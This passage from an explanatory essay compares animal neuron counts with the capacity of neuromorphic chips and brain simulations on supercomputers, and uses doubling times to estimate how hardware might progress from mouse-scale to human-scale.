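| Mouse | About 70 million | 1,200 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Cat | About 760 million | 110 | Compiled lists |
| Rhesus macaque | About 6.4 billion | 13 | Compiled lists |
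| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion | 3 | Compiled lists |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| African elephant | About 257 billion | 0.33 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |

Most of the relative increase in neurons from worm to human occurs between the worm and the mouse. A fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and a mouse has 500 times as many as the fly, but a human has only three times as many as a chimpanzee. Elephants have more neurons than humans, which counts against using total neurons as a measure of intelligence.

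### Counting the cells

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues made many of the modern neuron counts with the isotropic fractionator, which lowered the human figure to 86 billion. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues used it on a 2.7-kilogram whale brain in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025). They cut the right half into blocks, 148 of them from the cortex, and ground up each block in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stained the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, shook the liquid to spread them evenly, counted at least 60 nuclei in each of four small samples, and scaled the counts up to the full volume.

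That gives the number of cells of all kinds. To find the share that were neurons, they added an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons and checked how many of at least 500 nuclei it marked. Then they doubled the counts to include the left half.

In stereology, the older method, researchers count cells inside small frames on thin slices of tissue and extrapolate to the whole. A 2007 study using this method estimated that the minke whale's cortex has 12.8 billion neurons, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 3.2 billion. They attribute the difference to too little sampling in the earlier study, which used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per frame.

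Stereological estimates put the number of neurons in the pilot whale's cortex at more than 37 billion, over twice the human number. If correct, this would refute the idea that the number of cortical neurons explains human intelligence. A lower count from a second method looks more believable, mainly because the two methods roughly agree on the whale's other cells.

The whale's cortex has far more glial cells than neurons, so even small counting frames catch enough of them. Excluding blood-vessel cells, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted about 89 billion, compared with 98 billion in 2007. But they examined only one whale, and Herculano-Houzel, a co-author, helped invent the method and has long argued for the theory that the result supports, so an independent recount would be useful.

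### Why primates get more neurons per gram

Primates have an advantage over most other mammals because their neuron density falls much less as the brain grows. In most mammals, a brain with more neurons also has larger neurons, while in primates the average neuron stays about the same size. Primate brains are still no denser than mouse brains. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues put the mouse's cortical grey matter at up to 122,000 neurons per milligram, the human's at about 21,000 and the elephant's at under 4,000.

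Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues express this as a power law, in which the mass of the cortex rises with the number of its neurons raised to some exponent:

- Non-primates: mass ∝ neurons<sup>1.576</sup>, so ten times the neurons takes 38 times the mass
- Primates: mass ∝ neurons<sup>1.087</sup>, so ten times the neurons takes 12 times the mass

Herculano-Houzel's group calculated what a brain of 100 billion neurons would weigh under the rodent and primate scaling rules. It would weigh over 45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 109 tons under the rodent rule, but only 1.45 kilograms under the primate rule, in an animal of 73 kilograms, which is close to a person. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) takes its title from this similarity.

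Primates seem to be the exception. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, rodents are close relatives of primates but follow the same scaling rules as hoofed mammals and the elephant's group, which are more distantly related. Brain mass is therefore an unreliable basis for scaling computing estimates between species. A minke whale's cortex would have about 36 billion neurons if it were built like a primate's, more than ten times its actual number.

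### From neurons to years

Suppose that the hardware needed to match a brain is proportional to its neurons. The number of times that computing power must double to get from one brain to another is then the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

- Mouse to human: log<sub>2</sub>(86 billion ÷ 70 million) = log<sub>2</sub>(1,229) ≈ 10.3 doublings
- Macaque to human: log<sub>2</sub>(13.5) ≈ 3.8 doublings
- Chimpanzee to human: log<sub>2</sub>(3.07) ≈ 1.6 doublings

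Moravec estimated that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The table also includes the slower growth of memory and communication speeds described earlier, by factors of 1.6 and 1.4 every two years, respectively.

| Doubling time | Mouse to human | Macaque to human | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|---|
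| 12 months | 10 years | 4 years | 1.6 years |
| 18 months | 15 years | 6 years | 2.4 years |
| 24 months | 21 years | 8 years | 3.2 years |
| 2.9 years (speed of reading memory) | 30 years | 11 years | 4.8 years |
| 4.1 years (speed of links between chips) | 42 years | 15 years | 6.7 years |

The calculation assumes that matching a neuron takes the same amount of hardware in every species. For mice and humans, this is roughly consistent with Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates that matching a human brain takes 1,000 to 2,000 times as much arithmetic as matching a mouse brain, and 500 to 3,000 times as much memory. Counting synapses instead of neurons widens the range. At 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain has about 220 billion, so reaching the human brain's 100 to 1,000 trillion would take 9 to 12 doublings.

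It also assumes a fixed budget, but budgets can shrink or grow. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became vastly cheaper over those decades, but AI researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations, which cancelled the gain. With a larger budget, anyone who owned a chimpanzee-scale computer could reach human scale by buying two more, without waiting for better chips, if the links between them were fast enough.

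These are intervals between two levels of hardware. You can read them as the time between a mouse-like machine and a human-like one only if you assume that the software is ready at each level.

### Moravec's animals

Moravec made that assumption when he forecast four generations of robots, matched to the lizard, the mouse, the monkey and the human. Here is his conversion of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, applied to the housefly and human counts he used, and to modern counts for the others:

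| Animal | Neurons | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 100,000 | 100 |
| Lizard (brown anole to green iguana) | 3–29 million | 3,000–29,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 70,000 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 6.4 million |
| Human | 100 billion | 100 million |

The lowest estimate, for insects, is unreliable. Moravec equated the housefly with 100 MIPS, but he also called 1 MIPS "insect brainpower", which by his own conversion is enough for only 1,000 neurons.

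He cited evidence that robots could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow complex grey patches with 10 MIPS, as smart bombs did, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in clutter. His example of a 100-MIPS robot was Navlab, a Carnegie Mellon University self-driving vehicle, which he considered about equal to a housefly in mental power.

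But Navlab could do only a small part of what a housefly does, even though he estimated that the two had similar computing power. The van followed roads, while a fly finds food and mates, lands on ceilings and dodges hands. He had no robots above 10,000 MIPS to compare with animals, so his estimates for the mouse, monkey and human rest on the conversion alone.

### Do more neurons mean more intelligence?

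Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, so biologists long preferred to compare brain size with body size. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score 7 or 8, far above any other species. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* explains the usual reasoning that a large body needs a lot of brain tissue to run it, and any tissue left over is free for thinking.

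EQ is a poor guide to cognitive ability in other species. The African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. Capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, though gorillas have greater cognitive ability. In 2007 Deaner and colleagues found that brain size alone predicted cognitive ability across non-human primates better than EQ did. The minke whale also casts doubt on the assumption behind EQ that a larger body needs a larger brain to run it. The whale's body weighs several tons, but it has only 88 million neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, against about 700 million in humans.

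Herculano-Houzel and colleagues originally proposed that cognition follows the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls predicting that an elephant's cortex would have as few as 3 billion neurons. The team found 5.6 billion there and 251 billion in the cerebellum, which may have so many because the trunk is so hard to control. The combined total is three times the human one, so the original proposal fails, and they now emphasise the cortex alone. Narrowing the hypothesis is reasonable, but the elephant result prompted the change, so it can't also count as a successful test of the narrower version.

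Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give these figures for the cortex:

| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–9 billion (estimated) |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Killer whale | 6,052 g | 4.7 billion (predicted from brain mass) |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
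| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

This ranking is much more plausible than one by brain mass. Humans come first by a wide margin, followed by the great apes, then elephants and whales, then monkeys.

Birds provide some of the best support for using neuron counts to compare cognitive capacity. Their brains are small but densely packed. A raven has about 2.2 billion neurons, as many as a dog, and a blue-and-yellow macaw has about 3.1 billion. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, macaws have about as many neurons as macaques and baboons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. They call the number of neurons in the pallium, especially in regions that combine information from several senses, the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive capacity found so far across vertebrates.

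Among individual species, though, cortical neuron counts match cognitive ability only loosely. The giraffe has about as many cortical neurons as the rhesus macaque, but few people would expect it to solve problems as well. Elephants have nearly as many as chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that both animals cooperate and can recognise themselves in mirrors, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates elephants below chimpanzees at mirror recognition and tool use.

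Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues say that popular claims of whale intelligence lack solid behavioural evidence. That seems fair, but we also have too little evidence to be confident that whales rank below apes, because it is hard to give a seven-ton animal the tests psychologists give chimpanzees.

Neurons may also differ between species in what they can do. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have shorter, less branched dendrites than those in a giraffe's, with fewer of the spines that receive signals. All of the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35% in its hoofed relatives, so they may spend some of their energy keeping the brain warm. Intelligence may also not be one quantity. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* rejects the idea that primates are uniformly "more intelligent" than other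 mammals.

Counting cortical neurons instead barely changes the hardware calculation for the mouse, which has about 14 million of them and is still ten doublings short of a human. The chimpanzee's gap shrinks slightly, to about 1.3 doublings.

### From ape to human

A surprisingly small difference in the number of neurons separates chimpanzees from humans, who build computers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a little more brainpower can bring a very large gain in ability. He argues that evolution made fairly modest changes to an ape's brain, and the resulting species went to the Moon. If machines improve in the same way, a system could pass from chimpanzee level to human level with little warning.

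Some of the biology fits this reading. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to fast foetal growth that continues into early infancy, and says this required changes in the activity of only a few regulatory genes. *The human advantage* (Herculano-Houzel, 2016) traces humans' advantage to having more cortical neurons than any other animal.

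But the number of neurons alone is a poor explanation. Gorillas have perhaps a third more cortical neurons than chimpanzees and show no comparable leap in cognition, so extra neurons would have to start making a much larger difference somewhere above 9 billion. Counts also vary widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies in which individual counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion, from 14.7 to 32 billion and from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Some of that variation is surely measurement error, but if much of it is real, some people have twice as many cortical neurons as others. That is most of the gap between the average human and a chimpanzee, yet no one thinks language is limited to the people with the most neurons.

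The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of the difference to culture. People are unusually good at learning from each other, so skills build up over generations until a group knows far more than any member could have worked out alone. People had brains of about the present size for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote, so an increase in neurons doesn't explain those later developments.

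Culture can't be the whole explanation either. Chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes did not learn human language. Something in the human brain lets people absorb a culture, and it could be size, wiring or both.

Researchers disagree about how much the wiring changed, and much of the disagreement is about the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and abstract thought. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who found that this region makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's team found that it has the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. If neurons followed Brodmann's proportions, humans would have about 4.4 times as many prefrontal neurons as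 chimpanzees instead of 2.5 times, which is less than one additional doubling.

Other changes don't show up in a neuron count. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that reorganisation mattered at least as much as growth. It also describes large spindle-shaped neurons, much more numerous in humans than in apes, in areas involved in making decisions under uncertainty. The neurobiologist Jon Kaas adds that a growing brain has to reorganise its wiring just to keep working. Size and wiring therefore changed together, and because only one species made the step, their effects are very hard to separate.

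These explanations lead to different forecasts for machines. If scale explains most of the gap, the doubling times above are a reasonable guide to how soon a human-level machine would follow a chimpanzee-level one. If wiring does, the date depends on when someone finds the right design, and extra hardware helps only by making the search easier. If culture does, a larger machine needs access to what people have already learned, which might be easier for a computer to get than for an ape. Moravec pointed out that each animal has to learn for itself, while a factory could train one robot at great expense and copy what it learned to the rest.

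## Neuromorphic computers and the animal brains they are compared with

Companies and universities that build neuromorphic computers often compare them with animals. Intel likens its Hala Point to an owl. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than two billion artificial neurons and which its makers describe as close to a macaque. These comparisons are based only on neuron counts, which loosely predict ability even among real brains, and the artificial neurons are much simpler than an animal's.

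### How a chip handles one spike

IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, is a good example because its design is simple. It has 4,096 small units called cores, each with 256 input lines and 256 neurons. Every line crosses every neuron, so each core has 65,536 possible synapses, one at each crossing. According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), each core has 12.75 kilobytes of its own memory, which holds the synapses, the state of each neuron and the addresses to which the neurons send their spikes. Each synapse takes one bit, which records whether the line and the neuron are connected, so the synapses fill 8 of the 12.75 kilobytes.

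A spike goes through the chip in these steps:

1. The spike reaches a core on one of its input lines.
2. The core reads the 256 bits stored for that line, which show the neurons it connects to.
3. For each of those neurons, the core adds a weight to a stored number that stands for the neuron's voltage. The weight can be negative, and each neuron has only four to choose from.
4. On every tick of the simulation, normally 1,000 times a second, a circuit lets each voltage leak a little and compares it with a threshold. One circuit does this for all 256 neurons in turn.
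5. If a neuron has reached its threshold, it fires. The core looks up the neuron's destination, which is one input line on one core, and sends that address over the network that links the cores.
6. The network passes the address along to the right core, where the process starts again after a set delay of 1 to 15 ticks.

A message from a TrueNorth neuron needs to carry only an address, because spikes don't vary in size and only which neuron fired and when matters. One message can reach up to 256 neurons, since the receiving core already stores the connections. But each neuron can send to only one core, so it has at most 256 connections, compared with thousands for a typical neuron in the human brain.

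The design saves energy when few neurons are active, because a silent neuron sends no messages and causes no memory look-ups or additions. When a neuron fires, the weights are already next to the circuit that uses them, so the chip doesn't fetch them from a distant memory. TrueNorth uses about 26 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic event, so halving the number of spikes halves the energy used by synaptic events.

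Brains are a natural fit for this approach. In Physics Today's *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain* (2023), John Paul Strachan of Germany's Jülich Research Centre describes the brain's network as about 99% idle. He adds that hardware built for dense calculations would spend much of its time multiplying by zero if it ran such a network. Some engineering data is sparse too. Christian Mayr, who co-leads a neuromorphic project in Dresden, says that only 2 to 3% of each new video frame may be new information.

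The saving has limits. TrueNorth updates the voltage of every neuron on every tick, even if no input has arrived. Unused synapses also take up space on the chip, which *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) calls "dark silicon".

### Analog and digital neurons

TrueNorth is digital, so it calculates each neuron's voltage as a number. In an analog chip, a real voltage builds up and leaks away in a circuit, so the chip doesn't have to calculate it. BrainScaleS, a machine at Heidelberg University, has a separate analog circuit for every neuron but sends spikes between neurons as digital signals.

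The main attraction is speed. Electronic circuits are much smaller and faster than cells. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times faster than biology. At that rate it could simulate a day in about nine seconds, which is useful for studying learning and other slow processes.

Each analog neuron needs its own circuit, so analog neurons use a lot of chip area. Manufacturing also makes each circuit slightly different, so the same network may behave differently on two chips. Digital chips are more predictable. IBM's TrueNorth matched its software simulator spike for spike, which let the team write programs for it long before the chips were manufactured.

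SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, gives up more efficiency for flexibility. It runs its neurons as software on ordinary low-power processors, so a researcher can try a different kind of neuron by changing the program.

### What SyNAPSE set out to build

TrueNorth came from SyNAPSE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2008. In the call for proposals, part of which Modha (2008) reproduces in *SyNAPSE*, DARPA judged programmable machines to be a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex real-world settings. It wanted electronics that could scale to biological levels, and contrasted brains, which learn by themselves, with computers that depend on algorithms written by people.

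The long-term goal, according to IBM Research's *IBM's first cognitive computing chips mimic functions of the brain* (2011), was a system with ten billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses that used one kilowatt and took up less than two litres. The synapse target was inspired by estimates of human synapse counts, and Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10^14*, cite figures of 60 trillion and 240 trillion. The neuron target is less than an eighth of the human number. The programme's nearer aim was cat-level intelligence, according to Live Science's *Scientists Race to Create Cat-Level Artificial Brain*.

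Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team, announced the finished chip in 2014. The team had promised DARPA 1,024 cores and delivered four times as many. *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (Modha, 2014) also describes plans for a full rack of chips. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2016) announced that it would receive a 16-chip system.

| | SyNAPSE's long-term goal | TrueNorth chip | 16-chip system | Planned rack of 4,096 chips |
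|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10 billion | 1 million | 16 million | 4 billion |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 256 million | 4 billion | 1 trillion |
| Power | 1 kW | 0.07 W | 2.5 W | About 4 kW |

The chip met DARPA's target for that phase, one million neurons, but had nearly 400,000 times fewer synapses than the long-term goal. At 0.07 watts each, 4,096 chips would draw about 290 watts, but Modha expected a rack of them to draw about 4,000, presumably because of everything else a large machine needs. At that rate, a hundred trillion synapses would take 100 racks and 400 kilowatts, which is 400 times the power target.

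The programme also fell short on learning. The "P" in SyNAPSE stands for "plastic", and DARPA reports that the first phase produced electronic synapses whose strength could vary as biological ones do. But TrueNorth's synapses can't change while the chip runs, so it can't learn from experience or form memories. Engineers instead train a network on a conventional computer and load it onto the chip. *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (2016) describes how to train image-recognition networks to fit the chip. Modha said the team had "not built the brain, or any brain here", but he hoped to add learning later.

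### The other machines

*A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy in Big Data* (2016) gives figures for two of TrueNorth's contemporaries. Neurogrid, from Stanford University, has just over a million analog neurons on a single board. SpiNNaker has a million processors, each able to simulate about a thousand neurons, for a total of a billion.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
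|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid | 1 million | 6 billion | About 5,700 | – |
| TrueNorth, 16 chips | 16 million | 4 billion | About 250 | 2.5 W |
| SpiNNaker | Up to 1 billion | – | – | – |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | About 110 | Up to 2,600 W |
| DarwinWafer | 150 million | 6.4 billion | About 43 | About 100 W |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 50 | About 2,000 W |
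| SpiNNaker2, first half | Up to 5 billion (planned) | – | – | – |

SpiNNaker's million processors can each carry out 200 million instructions per second, or 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> in total, twice Moravec's estimate for the human brain. By his measure, SpiNNaker has hardware parity with a person, but its makers designed it to simulate networks of neurons, which his estimate did not cover.

Its successor, SpiNNaker2, is the only machine in the table with a larger planned capacity than Darwin Monkey. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* describes a half-size version being built in Dresden for up to five billion neurons.

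DeepSouth, which Western Sydney University announced in December 2023, is missing from the table because its makers advertised a speed. According to Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain*, it was to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. That is within the range of estimates for a human brain, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> synaptic events per second. But a machine can reach that rate with far fewer synapses than a brain has by using each one more often.

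DarwinWafer comes from the same university as Darwin Monkey and uses the same chip, Darwin3. Large neuromorphic machines usually link their chips across circuit boards. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DarwinWafer*, argue that these links are orders of magnitude worse than connections within a chip in capacity, delay and energy use. The delays can also alter forms of learning that depend on the exact timing of spikes. So the team mounted 64 chips on one silicon disc 30 centimetres across. Darwin Monkey's 960 chips would fill 15 such discs, which would draw about 1,500 watts, a quarter less than Darwin Monkey's 2,000. That reduction is much smaller than the argument about links would suggest, although the two power figures may come from different workloads.

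### Is Darwin Monkey the size of a macaque?

Zhejiang University has compared several of its machines to animals based on neuron count. In a Chinese popular-science article, Wang lists a fruit fly for the Darwin2 chip, a gecko for Darwin3, and a mouse for a 2020 computer called Mickey. The university compares Darwin Monkey to a macaque because it has about 2.2 billion neurons. EHangzhou's news report, *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025), extends the comparison from neuron count to thinking.

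A rhesus macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as Darwin Monkey. The name "Monkey" is a better fit for the cortex alone, where the macaque has 1.7 billion neurons.

Darwin Monkey falls far short of primate brains in synapses. It has about 50 per neuron, while the human brain has somewhere between 1,200 and 12,000 and the macaque brain also has thousands. Its total of 100 billion is less than half the rough estimate of 220 billion for a mouse. If each neuron had as many synapses as a human one, that total would be enough for only 8 to 83 million neurons, at best about as many as a mouse has.

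The same problem appears when you scale the machine up to a human brain:

- By neurons: 86 billion ÷ 2 billion = 43 machines, which would use 43 × 2,000 W = 86 kilowatts
- By synapses: 100 trillion ÷ 100 billion = 1,000 machines, which would use 1,000 × 2,000 W = 2 megawatts

With the high estimate of 1,000 trillion synapses, the second answer rises to 10,000 machines and 20 megawatts. None of these figures includes the links between machines.

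The synapse calculation is the better guide, because the 43 machines would have only 4.3 trillion synapses, about 4% of the 100 trillion needed. The thousand machines would have more than 20 times as many neurons as needed, so a sensible designer would use a different chip, with more memory and fewer neurons. A human brain runs on 20 watts, 100,000 times less than 2 megawatts.

Handling spikes would use only a small part of those 2 megawatts. Zhu and colleagues report 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation, so a hundred trillion synapses that each carry one spike per second would need only about 490 watts. The rest would presumably go to running so many chips, with their memory and links, however few spikes the network produces.

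### Vendor claims and published benchmarks

TrueNorth has some of the clearest published results on practical tasks. *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014), the *Science* paper that introduced the chip, reports that it used 63 milliwatts to detect and classify objects in a demonstration with video at 30 frames per second. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports that it processed 1,200 to 2,600 small colour images per second on 170 to 275 milliwatts, with accuracy close to the best of 2016. In *A Self-Driving Robot Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2016), researchers chose the chip for a mobile robot partly because it could run on a battery. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) claims that it used about a hundredth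 of the energy of conventional systems of the time on pattern-recognition benchmarks. These are useful achievements in perception, but none is close to the range of things a cat can do.

Intel's main claim for Hala Point is that it performs up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional deep networks, rivaling or exceeding GPUs. Intel measured this on a 14,784-layer network that received random noise as input, so it wasn't doing a useful task. Intel had also removed 90% of the network's connections, and only 10% of its units were active at a time, so it needed about a hundredth of the multiplications of a full network. Intel says the machine performs 20 quadrillion operations per second but can process only 380 trillion synapses per second, about a fiftieth as many. The larger figure seems to include work that the machine skipped. The machine is designed to skip that work,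 but a fairer comparison would be with a GPU running an equally sparse network.

Better evidence comes from Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory that houses Hala Point. Its researchers used an earlier Intel neuromorphic system to simulate how radiation spreads through materials. According to Physics Today, the simulation ran nearly as fast as on a conventional processor or GPU and used far less energy.

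In the main demonstration on Darwin Monkey, the machine ran a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for reasoning, writing and mathematics. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports no speed or accuracy for it. The result shows that the machine can run a modern AI model, but not that it can do what a macaque does, such as climb a tree. The model's abilities come from its training, not from the number of neurons in the machine.

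Liu and Lu (2025), in *神经拟态类脑计算机“悟空”问世*, a report for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, add that the machine can simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques in a preliminary way. Zhu and colleagues did similar work with DarwinWafer, fitting two zebrafish brain models on each chip and spreading a mouse brain model over 32 chips. They scored how well each model's connectivity matched the animal's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores, which don't measure behaviour, were 0.896 for the zebrafish and 0.645 for the mouse. The 32 chips have enough neurons for a mouse brain but only 3.2 billion synapses, less than 2% of the estimate for a real one.

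Some of the efficiency figures for DarwinWafer are also inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues report a peak of 64 trillion synaptic operations per second and a power draw of 100 watts, but at 4.9 picojoules per operation, that peak would require about 314 watts.

### One square millimetre of cortex

The best comparison between neuromorphic and ordinary computers comes from a benchmark that many groups have run, a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface. The model has about 100,000 simple spiking neurons, each connected to several thousand others. Senk and colleagues collected the results, counting only the energy used while the simulation runs.

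| System | Year | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (millionths of a joule) | Chip generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors | 2018 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 22 nm |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 20 | 4.4 | 130 nm |
| SpiNNaker, better software | 2019 | 1 | 0.60 | 130 nm |
| AMD processors | 2022 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 7 nm |
| One gaming GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 | 5 nm |
| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 28 nm |

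A single gaming GPU was almost four times as fast as SpiNNaker and used an eighth of the energy. But SpiNNaker's chips are several generations older, and newer chips have smaller circuits, which are faster and more efficient. Senk and colleagues project that SpiNNaker's design would beat all the recent processors and GPUs if it were made with comparable technology. That is plausible, since neuroAIx is also designed for spiking networks and beat the GPU on both speed and energy with older chips. Senk and colleagues also expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as efficient as SpiNNaker. That would give SpiNNaker2 an energy figure of 0.06 on this benchmark, roughly level with the 2023 GPU.

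The benchmark also shows that a machine's real capacity can fall far below its advertised number of neurons. The 2019 run used 12 circuit boards with a total of 10,368 processors, and each processor simulated about ten neurons on average. SpiNNaker's advertised capacity of a billion neurons is based on a thousand per processor. At the benchmark's density, the full machine would hold about ten million. This could be an underestimate, because some of the processors on those boards may have been idle.

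The table has no results for TrueNorth, Hala Point or the Darwin machines. The picojoule figures for TrueNorth and DarwinWafer are not directly comparable with the table's, though they are thousands of times lower, because they come from different networks, while the table's figures include whole-system power on a realistic network. BrainScaleS used 12 billionths of a joule per event, a quarter of the best result in the table, but on a reduced version of the model. The brain uses 19 to 760 quadrillionths of a joule per event, so BrainScaleS used at least about 16,000 times as much energy.

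A system passes the benchmark if the statistics of its spikes match those of a reference run, so the network doesn't need to have learned anything. Senk and colleagues note that these statistics barely change if each connection's weight is replaced by an average, although a brain is thought to store much of what it has learned in individual weights.

### What the designers want

Many designers would reply that they never aimed to match an animal's intelligence. Johannes Schemmel, who heads BrainScaleS, told Physics Today that the first goal is to learn whether biology offers a different way to compute, and whether such machines can help neuroscience. Sandia's Craig Vineyard is more interested in energy, because supercomputers can't keep growing if their power demands grow with them. Intel says Hala Point is not meant for modelling brains.

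This is a fair answer to anyone who criticizes TrueNorth for failing to match a cat, but it doesn't apply to everyone in the field. Liu and Lu list advancing artificial general intelligence among the purposes of Darwin Monkey, alongside saving energy and helping neuroscientists. Before Hala Point arrived, James Aimone of Sandia said there was "a lot of reason to expect" more biological-like capabilities at a billion neurons. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, he argues that neuromorphic computers will show their advantage best at brain-like scales, and that researchers had long been forced to think about small algorithms because the hardware was new.

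Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory told Physics Today that neuromorphic machines suit simulations of neurons but had yet to show an advantage on the hundreds of other applications that supercomputers run. Steve Furber, who led the construction of SpiNNaker, said that the hardware could already support larger spiking networks than most people knew how to use.

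## Brain simulations on supercomputers and what they leave out

Supercomputers have run far larger networks of spiking neurons than any neuromorphic machine. Three simulations have had at least as many neurons as the human brain's 86 billion, and two of those also reached 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for a human. None of the simulated brains can do what a person or even a fly does.

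### The cat-scale cortex

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM presented a simulated cortex with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses. IBM announced it as the first "near real-time" simulation to exceed the scale of a cat's cortex, which it put at about 760 million neurons and 6 trillion synapses. The simulation ran hundreds of times slower than a living brain, on a Livermore supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory.

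Within days Henry Markram sent IBM's chief technology officer an open letter calling the claim a hoax. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was simulating about 10,000 neurons of rat cortex in great detail, also on IBM hardware. He thought Modha's result didn't come close to an ant's brain. He objected that its neurons were points, without branches or realistic ion channels, and that anyone with a big enough computer could make a billion points interact. He noted that Izhikevich had simulated 100 billion of them in 2005.

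IBM replied that it stood by the scientific integrity of the work. The paper had claimed less than the headlines. It compared the simulation with a cat's brain only in scale, and it presented the simulator as a scientific instrument for testing ideas about the cortex. It described its neurons as "phenomenological", meaning that the equations copy the way a neuron fires but not the mechanism.

Markram was right that the cat comparison implied much more than a count of neurons and synapses could support, and "near real-time" was generous. But he had no evidence that adding neurons' branches and ion channels would make a simulation behave like a cat. Earlier that year he had said that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. He later launched the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ended in 2023 without producing such a model. Tangermann writes in *Scientists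 Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the project largely failed despite considerable government funding.

### Human-sized networks

IBM's next record was a 2012 simulation by Wong, Preissl and colleagues with 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain has, and 137 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 1,542 seconds, or about 26 minutes. The team was testing the design of IBM's unfinished TrueNorth chip, so the network consisted of about two billion simulated cores and had only about 260 synapses per neuron. The team connected the cores according to a map of the long-distance links between regions of the macaque brain. It said plainly that this was not a realistic simulation of a human brain.

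Fudan University's Digital Twin Brain, from 2024, has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, or ten hours of computing. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. A one-millimetre cube of tissue is about a hundred cell widths on each side and has room for about a million cells, so Schons's description of the scan as a million times coarser than the width of a cell only makes sense as a comparison of volumes. A scan at that resolution can't show which neuron connects to which. The team also had to reduce the synapses to about 600 per neuron, which Schons considers five to ten times too few.

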